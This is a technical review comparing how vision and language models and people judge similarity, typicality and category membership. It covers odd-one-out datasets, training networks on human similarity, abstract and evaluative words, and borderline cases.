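Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected odd-one-out judgments at three levels of detail for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025. Their dataset, called Levels, contains answers from 473 people, who each judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs. Five people judged each triplet. There were three types:

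- In coarse triplets, the three photographs came from three different categories.
- In fine triplets, all three came from the same category.
- In class-boundary triplets, two came from one category and the third from another.

ImageNet has many categories of dogs and birds, so the researchers first merged its 1,000 categories into 717 groups to keep these animals from dominating the test. To make a fine triplet, they chose a group, then one original category within it, and took all three photographs from that category. A fine triplet of dogs shows three dogs of the same breed, so people have to compare things like colour, pose and setting, whereas Peterson and colleagues' animal pictures let them compare different species. A triplet of a crow, a parrot and an owl would fall between the coarse and fine levels.

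Muttenthaler and colleagues measured agreement among people by leaving out one person at a time, as in the noise ceiling for THINGS. Agreement was 61.9% for coarse triplets, 65.9% for fine ones and 89.2% for class-boundary ones. People also responded faster to the types of triplet they agreed on more, typically taking 3.3 seconds over a coarse triplet, 3.1 over a fine one and 2.0 over a class-boundary one.

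People therefore agreed slightly more about three photographs from one category than about three from different categories. The calculation above assumes that judgments within a category are less reliable, which is not true for every task. Researchers have to measure the ceiling at each level before they can attribute a low score to noise.

### Training networks on human similarity

Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained networks to be more like people. They did not use the Levels judgments for this, so Levels remained an independent test. The training used the older THINGS choices, in four steps:

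1. Take a "teacher", a large version of SigLIP, which had learned to match images with text. Fit a linear transformation of its features to the THINGS choices. This raised the share of choices it predicted from 44% to 62%.
2. Sort the ImageNet photographs into clusters using the transformed features, and draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each triplet, use the teacher to calculate the probability that each of the three pairs is the most similar.
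4. Adjust the weights of a second network, the "student", until its probabilities match the teacher's, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights.

For a single triplet, the mismatch that the fourth step reduces is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the teacher's probability for pair *k* and $q_k$ is the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. Matching probabilities instead of single answers also teaches the student which triplets are difficult.

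The researchers trained seven student networks. These are the percentages of triplets on which each network chose the most common human answer before and after training.

| Student | Original training | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Classifying images | 40 → 67 | 51 → 59 | 92 → 94 |
| ViT-B | Classifying images | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
| ViT-L | Classifying images | 35 → 69 | 41 → 60 | 94 → 94 |
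| CapPa | Writing captions | 43 → 66 | 49 → 60 | 70 → 93 |
| DINOv1 | Images without labels | 52 → 66 | 63 → 63 | 90 → 94 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
| SigLIP | Matching images with text | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| Average | | 44 → 67 | 52 → 61 | 87 → 94 |
| Agreement among people | | 62 | 66 | 89 |

Before the training, all seven networks did better on fine triplets than on coarse ones. Broad categories can produce a high score, as found earlier, but only if the network groups them as people do. The original networks were good at telling which photograph came from another category, but much worse at judging which categories are alike. For example, the original ViT-B placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, it placed lizards closer to other animals.

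Training also affected how well networks agreed with people within a category. ViT-B and DINOv1 have the same design and were trained on the same photographs, but only ViT-B was trained with category labels. It matched people on 46% of fine triplets, compared with 63% for DINOv1. A likely reason is that a classifier has to give every photograph in a category the same label, so it can discard differences between them that people notice. The results for the three sizes of ViT fit this explanation, since all three did well on class-boundary triplets but the larger ones did worse on fine triplets.

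### What the training changed

The training raised the average score by 23 percentage points on coarse triplets but by only 9 on fine ones. This difference is unsurprising, since nearly all of the human choices used in the training compare objects from different categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues were more surprised that the fine scores improved at all.

In one control, the students copied a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices. Their average score on fine triplets still rose from 52% to 58%, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on human judgments. For coarse triplets, the same control produced less than half of the gain.

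In the other control, the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each network's own features to the THINGS choices and did no further training. The average rose from 44% to 55% on coarse triplets but fell from 52% to 50% on fine ones. A network can therefore get better at predicting human choices across categories without getting better within them.

After the full training, all seven networks exceeded the human agreement figure on coarse and class-boundary triplets, but none reached it on fine ones. Networks are scored on how often they match the most common answer of all five people, while the human figure measures how often the most common answer of four people predicts the fifth person's. Individual answers are harder to predict than a group's most common answer, so a good network can exceed the human figure. The shortfall of 3 to 7 points on fine triplets therefore probably understates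 the remaining gap.

Response times provide a second comparison, because if a network captures what makes a triplet difficult, it should be less certain about the triplets that people take longer to judge. Before the training, the networks' uncertainty correlated with people's response times at 0.05 to 0.16 on fine triplets, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 on class-boundary ones. The training raised the correlation at every level.

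### Do newer networks do better?

There is little sign that later vision networks agree with people better within categories than the networks Peterson and colleagues tested, which are now more than a decade old. On Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the older classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 each matched people on 50% of fine triplets, close to the average of 52% for the seven newer networks before training.

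They also tested the seven networks on Peterson and colleagues' original pictures. The networks' Spearman correlations with human ratings, averaged over the five single domains, ranged from 0.22 to 0.47 before training. Unfitted VGG's scores in the original study correspond to an average correlation of about 0.59. The two studies used different correlations and computed the networks' similarities differently, so this comparison does not show that the newer networks are worse, but it gives no evidence of progress either.

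After the training on human similarity, the correlations were between 0.45 and 0.52 in the single domains and between 0.66 and 0.71 on the mixed set. The networks improved on animals and automobiles but showed no clear gain on fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and automobiles. The reliability of the human ratings may also matter, because the three sets on which the networks improved (animals, automobiles and the mixed set) have the most reliable ratings and so had the most room for improvement.

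Large models that handle both text and images did somewhat better on Levels. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed two of Google's models the three photographs in turn and asked which was least like the others. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the most common human answer on 55% of coarse triplets, 59% of fine ones and 89% of class-boundary ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61%, 61% and 90%. On fine triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than six of the seven vision networks before their training but remained below the human agreement figure of 66%.

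These scores come from the models' answers, while the other scores come from distances between activations. A model could reason its way to a human-like answer even if its internal similarities were quite different from people's. Both Gemini models are also older than today's leading models, which may do better.

None of these tests included the networks that Mehta and Bonner trained on eight broad classes, so it is unclear how well those networks agree with people within a single category.

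### Which features count among birds?

The features people use to compare items can depend on what else is in the set. Wings help separate the birds from the tools in a mixed set, but every item in a set of birds has wings, so people have to compare other features, such as size, colour or beak shape.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how to describe such effects. In 1977, Amos Tversky rejected the idea that similarity is a distance between points in a space, partly because people's judgments depend on context. In 1986, Nosofsky showed that distances can predict human judgments very well if the weight of each dimension changes with the context. A simple version of this idea is

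$$d_{ij}=\sum_k w_k\,|x_{ik}-x_{jk}|$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the value of item *i* on feature *k*, and $w_k$ is the weight of that feature in the current context.

For example, suppose a crow differs from a parrot by one unit of colour and from an ostrich by one unit of size, and the parrot and the ostrich differ by one unit of each. If size has a weight of 2 and colour a weight of 1, the crow and the parrot are the closest pair, so the ostrich is the odd one out. If the weights are reversed, the parrot is the odd one out. A network might represent both features accurately and still disagree with people because it weights them differently from people.

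A low score within a category need not mean that the network lacks the relevant knowledge. Peterson and colleagues point out that classifiers have to separate 1,000 very different categories, and the features that help with that task may not be the ones that matter most when people compare two fruits. Fitting new weights to VGG's features improved the match with people in all five domains, even on new pictures. The features therefore contained more of what people use than the unfitted similarities suggested.

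Weights fitted to one domain worked badly in others. Those fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variance for furniture, compared with 19% for VGG without fitting. People may use different features for animals and furniture. Another explanation, from Peterson and colleagues, is that 120 pictures from a single domain contain information about only some of VGG's thousands of features, so the weights of the rest are poorly estimated.

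Another of their results suggests that one fixed set of weights can account for most of what separate sets explain, so changes in weights between domains may matter less than the poor transfer implies. A single set of weights, fitted to all six sets at once, explained 60% of the variance, compared with an average of 68% for the separate fits. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first pools ratings from sets that may differ in their average similarity.

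### A model that takes context into account

The model that Born and colleagues built in 2026 adjusts its weights to the context automatically. It computes the similarity of images *i* and *j*, given a context image *c*, as

$$s_{ij|c}=x_i^{\top}A_c\,x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two images' features after a transformation fitted to human choices, and $A_c$ is a matrix that the model calculates from the context image. If $A_c$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the context has no effect. Other matrices give more weight to some combinations of features and less to others. In the earlier example with the deer, the model gives more weight to what animals have in common and less to what vehicles have in common.

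The reported improvement of up to 15% is relative to the accuracy of a model without context, so the gain in percentage points is smaller. For three networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already trained on human similarity, adding context raised accuracy from 58.5–59.8% to 67.2–68.7%, or about 9 percentage points. Context therefore helped even after the networks had become more human-like in general.

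However, the experiment does not test what happens when all the items are birds. To exclude trivial choices, Born and colleagues removed every triplet in which two or more images came from the same ImageNet category, which left no triplets drawn from a single category.

Some of the 9-point improvement may come simply from giving the model information about the central image, rather than from a change in the features people use. People in this task chose the two images most like the central one, so the "odd one out" was an image they had not chosen. A model with fixed weights could make the same choice by comparing each image with the central one, but the model without context had no information about the central image.

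A more direct test would be to have people rate the similarity of the same pairs of birds in two experiments, one with only birds and one that also included tools and vehicles. If the ranking of the bird pairs changed by more than noise in the ratings could explain, no network with a single fixed set of similarities could fully match people in both.

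## Does the agreement hold for abstract and evaluative words?

A photograph can show a dog but not justice, so researchers comparing networks and people on abstract concepts have to use words. *What we mean when we say semantic* (2024), a glossary that a group of researchers voted on, gives an older and a newer definition of abstractness. In the older definition, an abstract word names something that people cannot perceive with the senses or act upon. In the newer one, an abstract word is one that people understand mainly through language, and partly through emotion and introspection.

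Evaluative words, such as "good", "fair" and "cruel", express a judgment about what they describe. They matter most for the hope, described at the start of this report, that engineers could refer an AI system to human values it has already learned.

### Measuring similarity between words

The human side of the comparison is much the same as with pictures. People rate how similar two words are, or pick the odd one out of three. For the model, researchers can use any of these:

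- A static embedding, such as word2vec or fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in text.
- The activations of a language model as it reads the word. These depend on the layer and on the surrounding text.
- The model's own answers to questions about which words are alike.

The usual measure of dissimilarity between two words' lists of numbers is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the lists. Answers require an extra step that converts many separate choices into distances.

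### 77 language models and 128 objects

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open-weight language models, which anyone can download, on 128 of the THINGS concepts. They used each model's answers to 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to X: Y or Z?"

The researchers then placed the 128 concepts as points in a 30-dimensional space so that the distances reproduced the model's choices. In this method, the probability that the model chooses *j* over *k* as more similar to *i* is $f(D_{ik}-D_{ij})$, where *D* is the squared distance between two points and *f* is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. Finally, they rotated, scaled and shifted the model's points to fit the human embedding from the THINGS judgments as closely as possible. The score,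 $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the human positions that the fitted points explain.

The scores ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J, an early open model, to 0.492 for a version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The strongest predictor of a high score was instruction tuning, which is further training to follow users' requests. These are some of the models that Studdiford and colleagues tested both without and with it:

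| Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's. But the scores come from the models' answers, so a model that represents the concepts well but answers badly will also score low. FastText, which cannot follow instructions, scored notably high when the researchers used its embeddings directly. GPT-5.4, which they added for comparison, scored lower than some open models despite doing much better on a standard reasoning benchmark.

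Broad categories may also contribute. Instruction-tuned models placed items from the same category closer together and items from different categories further apart. If we divide the list into foods (31 items), animals (20) and everything else, 56% of the pairs contain items from different groups. That gives a Var(*C*) of 0.246, almost the maximum.

Studdiford and colleagues also calculated scores within categories and found better agreement for furniture and containers than for animals and foods. This comparison is hard to interpret because the groups differ in size. In 30 dimensions, two arrangements of seven containers are easier to rotate into alignment than two arrangements of 31 foods, even if the arrangements have little in common.

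Individual concepts matched better if people rated them as more concrete or more typical of their category, and worse if the word had several meanings. Multiple meanings may have lowered the match partly because the people saw photographs while the models read words. A person who sees a picture of a knotted ribbon knows what it is, but a model that reads "bow" might take it for a weapon. The effect of concreteness is limited evidence about abstract words, because every THINGS concept is concrete.

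The researchers repeated the analysis with 213 emotion words, including "love", "dread" and "rage". Instruction tuning and wider internal layers again predicted higher scores. The same kinds of model therefore tend to score higher on both lists, but every model could still agree with people far less about emotions than about objects.

### Concreteness as a broad contrast

Mixing concrete and abstract words in a list can raise a similarity score, just as mixing animals and vehicles in a set of photographs can. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, measured this effect with 40 German nouns of varying concreteness. Forty people collectively judged all 9,880 possible triplets of these nouns, then rated how concrete each word was.

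The human dissimilarity matrix correlated at 0.53 with word2vec's, 0.51 with fastText's, 0.37 and 0.24 with those of two versions of BERT, and 0.14 with GPT-2's. All of these models are old. For BERT and GPT-2, the researchers used only the input embeddings, before the rest of the network processes them, so the low scores are weak evidence about the full models.

When Iaia and colleagues removed information about concreteness from the models' embeddings, the correlations fell by an average of 20.6%. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling changed them by less than 7.6% each. The formula for the combined score gives a similar result when differences in concreteness replace the category contrast. Those differences correlated at about 0.53 with the human matrix and 0.30 with fastText's, so they contribute 0.53 × 0.30, or about 0.16, to fastText's score of 0.51.

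Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and language models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. Their results don't support the claim about other dimensions, because about four fifths of the agreement remained after concreteness was accounted for. The results show only that the other properties they tested cannot explain the remaining agreement. The experiment may also overstate how much concreteness matters in general, since the researchers chose their words from the group of nouns in which concreteness varied most, and included eight clearly concrete and eight clearly abstract ones.

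A score for a list that mixes abstract words with other words cannot show whether a model agrees with people about the abstract ones, which must be tested separately.

### Listing properties and rating words

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 language models on abstract words, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. It compared the kinds of thing each word brings to mind, rather than measuring similarity between words. For "art", for example, a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

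In the first experiment, each model listed four properties or situations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and did so ten times. Another model then sorted the answers into four types: sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social content, and verbal associations. For each type, the researchers correlated its share of the model's answers with its share of people's answers across all the words, then averaged the four correlations. A second experiment used a different list of words and different types. In a third, the models rated nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion, morality and polarity. These are the best average correlations with people, and those the researchers expected between two groups of people:

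| Task | Words | Best model | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| List four properties | 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List five properties | 236 abstract words, half of them for emotions | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate on 14 dimensions | 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the first experiment, the models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less often. They were also more like one another than like people. Larger models did better at rating words but not at listing properties. Sorting the answers by hand made almost no difference to the scores.

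Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can answer questions about these dimensions but do not use them as people do when responding freely. The ceiling for the listing tasks is demanding, however, because it compares one group of people with another, and averaging within each group smooths out individual differences. One person who listed four properties per word would also match the group much less closely than 0.97. Ten lists from the same model may be more like ten lists from one person than one list from each of ten people.

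An earlier and larger comparison found that models were closest to people on content that does not come directly from the senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions, using the same instructions people had received. Seven dimensions, such as valence (how good or bad a thing is), arousal and concreteness, were not directly about the senses or movement. Six were about the senses, and five were about actions with different parts of the body.

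Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings agreed with a person's ratings less closely than another person's did. They found no evidence of this in 16 of 28 comparisons for the non-sensory dimensions, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. For GPT-4, they found no evidence of it on any of the seven non-sensory dimensions. When they used RSA to compare the words' profiles within each set of dimensions, the models again matched people best on the non-sensory ones.

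They also sorted the words by concreteness into groups of 100 and found no overall trend in how well the models matched people, although the match on sensory dimensions may be better for more concrete words. Models therefore don't necessarily score lower on abstract words, at least when the property to rate is specified.

This study's standard is more lenient than the one Chlapanis and colleagues used, because a single person's ratings are noisy. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. The average ratings of a very large group would then correlate with each person's at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model whose ratings correlate with a typical person's at 0.55 would match that person better than another person does, but would still miss much of what people share.

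Other results are mixed. Chlapanis and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2025) found nine language models differed persistently from people on abstract concepts and on emotional and social dimensions, though larger models did better. Pezzelle and colleagues (2021) found that training on images as well as text improved the match with people for pairs of concrete words but did little for abstract ones.

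### Do people agree about abstract words?

If people disagree more about abstract words, even a perfect model would score lower on them. Wang and Bi (2021, *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*) tested for such disagreement with 20 adults and 90 Chinese words. The words ranged from physical objects to social, emotional and logical concepts such as "relationship" and "effect" (Concepticon, *Concept list Wang 2021 90*). The more abstract a word was, the more people differed in how they related it to other words and in how their brains responded to it.

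In *Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models*, Johns (2024) built a separate model of word meaning for each of 500 Reddit users, using at least 3.8 million words of text per user. Word meanings differed significantly between users, and the words' concreteness explained part of the variation.

People also disagree about the meanings of ordinary concrete words. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023) used similarity judgments and found that even common nouns have several variants of meaning, and that most people a speaker meets will not share the speaker's variant. The judgments were highly reliable and people fell into clusters, so the differences were not just noise. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) reviews such findings and notes that people also tend to assume others share their understanding of a word.

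However, *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* (Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues, 2026) found that brain activity was more consistent from person to person for abstract nouns than for concrete ones. The study compared brain scans from three experiments with 806 nouns in total. In one network of regions, consistency and concreteness correlated at −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38 in the three experiments.

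The two kinds of result may be compatible. If all abstract words produce a similar pattern of activity, people's responses to "justice" will look alike even when they disagree about whether justice is closer to mercy or punishment. Measuring consistency for each word does not show how people distinguish one abstract word from another.

Strong disagreement between individuals need not lower the ceiling much, because averaging over more people makes the data more reliable, as the earlier calculation for single categories showed. If any two people's judgments correlate at only 0.3, the average over 30 people still has a reliability of 0.93. Consistent with this, Chlapanis and colleagues found high ceilings for abstract words, so unreliable human data cannot explain the models' low scores for listing properties. Xu and colleagues also allowed for human disagreement, by comparing models with individual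 people. Studdiford and colleagues scored their models against a single human embedding without correcting for disagreement. Iaia and colleagues collected only one answer for each triplet, so they could not check whether people agreed.

*Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers who study abstract concepts, points out that averaging also removes individual differences. A model can therefore match the average without sharing anyone's concept.

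### Shifting meanings and small lists

Some disagreement arises because people understand the same word in different senses. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* compared brain responses in speakers of English and Mandarin. The Mandarin speakers understood "equality" in a more mathematical sense and the English speakers in a more social one. A classifier recognised responses to "causality" with an accuracy of 0.89 within English and 0.80 within Mandarin, but only 0.62 across the two languages. The samples were small, and differences in translation might explain some of the gap between the languages.

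Translation may also have affected the first experiment by Chlapanis and colleagues, which used English versions of a German word list. But their second experiment used different words and gave almost the same result.

People may also compare abstract words by a different relation than concrete ones. An onion is similar to a carrot but only associated with a knife. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* reports a finding by Hill, Reichart and Korhonen that people organise concrete concepts mainly by similarity and abstract ones mainly by association. This should help models that learn from which words occur together. But Chlapanis and colleagues found that models relied on verbal association even more than people do, so a model could rely on it too much when comparing abstract words.

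The choice of words also adds uncertainty. Forty nouns, 90 words and 128 objects are small samples of a vocabulary, and each list reflects what its makers wanted to vary. Lists that contrast clear extremes also leave out the words that are hardest to classify. *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings* (2023) found that people agree about the concreteness of words such as "cat" and "glory" but disagree considerably about words between these extremes. List size does not explain the main conflict in the evidence, because Chlapanis and colleagues found both a close match and a poor one with several hundred words each, and how close the match was varied with the task.

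### What the alignment argument needs

An AI system can act on human values through concepts it has already learned only if its evaluative concepts agree with people's. A model could match people's similarity judgments for animals, musical instruments and foods exactly, even if its concept of cruelty differed from theirs.

Supporters of the argument can reply that evaluative words should be easier for a language model than words for objects. Fairness has no colour or shape, and people learn much of what it is from what others say. They also write about it constantly in reviews, complaints, advice and court judgments. GPT-3.5's ratings support this reply. The model learned only from text, yet its ratings of how good or bad things are correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings. It matched people much less well on most sensory and motor dimensions.

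Valence is a broad contrast between good and bad. On a list that mixed good words with bad ones, a model could score well just by separating the two groups. It would not need to distinguish "cruel", which concerns suffering, from "unfair", which concerns how people share things, or "dishonest", which concerns truth. A more informative test would compare bad words only with other bad words.

The difference between rating and listing matters here too, because a model asked to rate a word for morality has been told what to consider, while a system acting on its own has to bring up the moral aspects of a situation unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues searched the activations of Google's Gemma models and found features that tracked sensory, social and emotional content. Strengthening these features made the model list more properties of the corresponding type. This causal effect is stronger evidence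 than a correlation alone, but it concerns broad types of content, not particular values.

People and models can also agree about how words relate to one another but apply them differently. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* distinguishes a concept's intension, the properties that define it, from its extension, the things it covers. Two people can agree that "fair" is close to "just" and far from "cruel", yet disagree about whether a particular tax is fair. An AI system that acts on the concept of fairness has to judge particular cases like this one.

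## Do networks and people agree about typical and borderline cases?

It can be hard to say whether a tax is fair because it may have some features of a fair tax and lack others. Concrete categories also have borderline cases, and some of their undisputed members are better examples than others. Psychologists have measured how people judge both borderline cases and typicality.

### Robins, penguins and bookends

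In a 1975 study, Eleanor Rosch asked 209 native English speakers to rate how good an example of its category each item was, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). Her list had 565 items in ten categories (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021, *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*). People rated robins as more typical birds than penguins, and chairs as more typical furniture than clocks.

People also confirm that a robin, a typical bird, is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is one, and they learn a category faster from typical members. They are more willing to believe that all birds have an unfamiliar property if they hear that robins have it than if they hear that penguins do. One explanation is that people compare each item with a prototype, a summary of what the category's members are like. Rosch and Mervis held that for most categories people must form the prototype from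 the items they encounter.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then asked them again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. For items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that people changed their minds up to 22% of the time about borderline cases, such as whether an olive is a fruit.

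Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), reanalysed these data and found that the probability of a "yes" largely follows typicality along a threshold curve. Some items departed from the curve, partly because unfamiliar items received misleading typicality ratings. A simple curve of this kind is

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-\theta)}}$$

where *t* is the item's typicality, θ is the threshold at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and *k* sets how sharply the answers change there.

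Suppose a person has a threshold of 5 on a ten-point scale, a network has a threshold of 6, and *k* is 4 for both. Both will almost certainly accept an item with a typicality of 9 and reject one with a typicality of 2. For an item at 5.5, the person accepts 88% of the time and the network 12%. A test of only clear members and clear non-members could not distinguish the two.

Clear cases can also hide a difference between a network's concept and people's. A network whose concept of a bird was "small flying animal" would sort robins from chairs perfectly, but it would exclude penguins and include bats. The class-boundary triplets in the Levels dataset do not test for this, because people judging them never had to decide whether a doubtful item belonged to a category.

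### Typical photographs

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) ran an early test of typicality in networks, reported in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*. They chose 16 photographs for each of eight categories: bananas, bathtubs, coffee mugs, envelopes, pillows, soap dispensers, table lamps and teapots. Thirty people rated how well each picture fitted their idea of the category. The researchers used the strength of a network's response to the correct category as its typicality rating.

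Averaged over the categories, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.67 for AlexNet and for a similar network called OverFeat, and 0.63 for the deeper GoogLeNet. An older computer-vision method that did not use a deep network scored 0.28. The ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92, so disagreement among people does not explain why the networks' correlations were lower.

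The averages hide large differences between categories. OverFeat scored 0.82 on bananas, but the three networks scored only 0.07 to 0.38 on teapots. With 16 pictures, though, a true correlation of 0.67 could easily be measured as anything from about 0.3 to 0.9. The individual ratings are more informative. People preferred a yellow banana without spots, while OverFeat rated a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. People also rated bed pillows as more typical than decorative ones, and OverFeat did the reverse, perhaps because its training photographs included few bed pillows.

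GoogLeNet was the best of the three networks at recognising objects but no better at predicting typicality. Similarly, Muttenthaler and colleagues later found that larger classifiers, among newer networks, matched people less well on photographs from a single category. Better object recognition therefore does not guarantee closer agreement with people about which members of a category are typical.

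### Typical words

Misra and colleagues tested language models on Rosch's 565 items in two ways. For each item, they measured the probability that a model would complete a sentence such as "A robin is a" with the category name, "bird". They also gave the model a sentence with an invented word, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the probability of "All birds can dax". If typicality affects models as it affects people, both probabilities should be higher for robins than for penguins.

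The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41 in the first test and from 0.27 to 0.45 in the second. The models included BERT and GPT-2, which are now old. In the first test, a much simpler program that only counts sequences of up to five words scored nearly as high as several of them. "A robin is a bird" is five words long, so some of the agreement may reflect how often people write such sentences. Larger models generally did better at completing the sentences but not at extending the invented properties.

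Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They combined the items from McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment and two of Rosch's, which gave 1,049 items in 34 categories. To see whether the models form the same categories as people, they followed these steps:

1. Take the model's embedding of each word.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with the k-means algorithm, using as many clusters as there are human categories.
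3. Compare the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that match no better than chance.

The models averaged about 0.45 with input-layer embeddings and about 0.55 with each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or exceeded models a hundred times larger.

Shani and colleagues measured typicality by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". The correlation between these similarities and human ratings reached 0.38 for BERT. It was below 0.15 for most of the decoder models, which learn to predict the next word and include nearly all of today's chatbots. The layers that were best at separating categories, such as birds and furniture, matched human typicality ratings less closely than the input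 layer did.

The low typicality correlations are weaker evidence about what the models know, partly because they come from the input layer, like the scores Iaia and colleagues reported for BERT and GPT-2. Cosine similarity to a category name is also only one measure of typicality, and Lake and colleagues' networks did better with a different one. Misra and colleagues used sentence probabilities and obtained correlations of at least 0.24 from older and smaller models, on a list that makes up about half of the newer one. Some of the larger models might therefore do better if researchers measured their answers. Shani and colleagues needed access to embeddings, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

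### Compression and detail

Shani and colleagues propose a reason for the difference: models compress concepts more aggressively, while people keep more detail. To compare the two, they score a set of categories by

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta D$$

The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 1 bit if they form two categories of four, and 3 bits if each item has its own category. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category, and β, set to 1, is the weight of this distance. A low total means that a few compact categories cover the items well.

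The clusters from the models had lower totals than the human categories, whatever the number of clusters. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are more efficient in this statistical sense, and that people accept some inefficiency because detailed concepts help them reason flexibly.

However, the method could produce much of this difference. The k-means algorithm groups items to make *D* as small as possible in the embedding space. People formed their categories without knowing those embeddings, so their categories should have a larger *D* even if people store concepts just as compactly. The comparison shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's embeddings, but it is poor evidence about how people represent concepts. The results on categories and typicality do not depend on this comparison.

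### How clear cases raise the overall figure

Suppose that two classifiers decide whether each item in a set belongs to a category. They give the same answer for 95% of the clear cases and 50% of the borderline ones. If each says yes to half of the borderline items, flipping coins would also produce 50% agreement. With a share *b* of borderline items, the overall agreement is

$$0.95(1-b)+0.50b=0.95-0.45b$$

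| Borderline items in the set | Overall agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| 5% | 92.8% |
| 10% | 90.5% |
| 25% | 83.8% |
| 50% | 72.5% |
| All | 50.0% |

Every row uses the same classifiers. When 5% of the items are borderline, the classifiers appear to agree almost as well as they would with no borderline items. Raising their agreement on the borderline items from 50% to 90% would add only 2 percentage points to overall agreement.

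Many stimulus sets contain few borderline items because their makers remove them. For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues dropped concepts that people did not name as expected. Such selection makes sense for a study of clear objects, but a high score on the resulting set is little evidence that networks and people agree about borderline cases.

### Photographs that people label differently

CIFAR-10 contains photographs, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high, in ten categories: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. It has more doubtful cases than many image collections. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to label 200 pictures each. This gave 511,400 labels for 10,000 photographs, or about 51 per photograph. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how often people chose each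 category for each photograph.

Most of the photographs are easy to categorize. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) reports that people chose the official label 95% of the time on average, but the rate for individual photographs ranged from 9% to 100%.

To compare a network's confidence with the human answers, researchers can use the cross-entropy:

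$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log q_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of people who chose category *c*, and $q_c$ is the probability the network gives it. Suppose 60% of people call a picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. A network that gives probabilities of 0.99 for cat and 0.01 for dog scores 1.85, using natural logarithms. A network that gives 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog scores 0.67, the lowest possible value for this picture. Both networks have the same best guess, so a measure based only on that guess would be the same for both.

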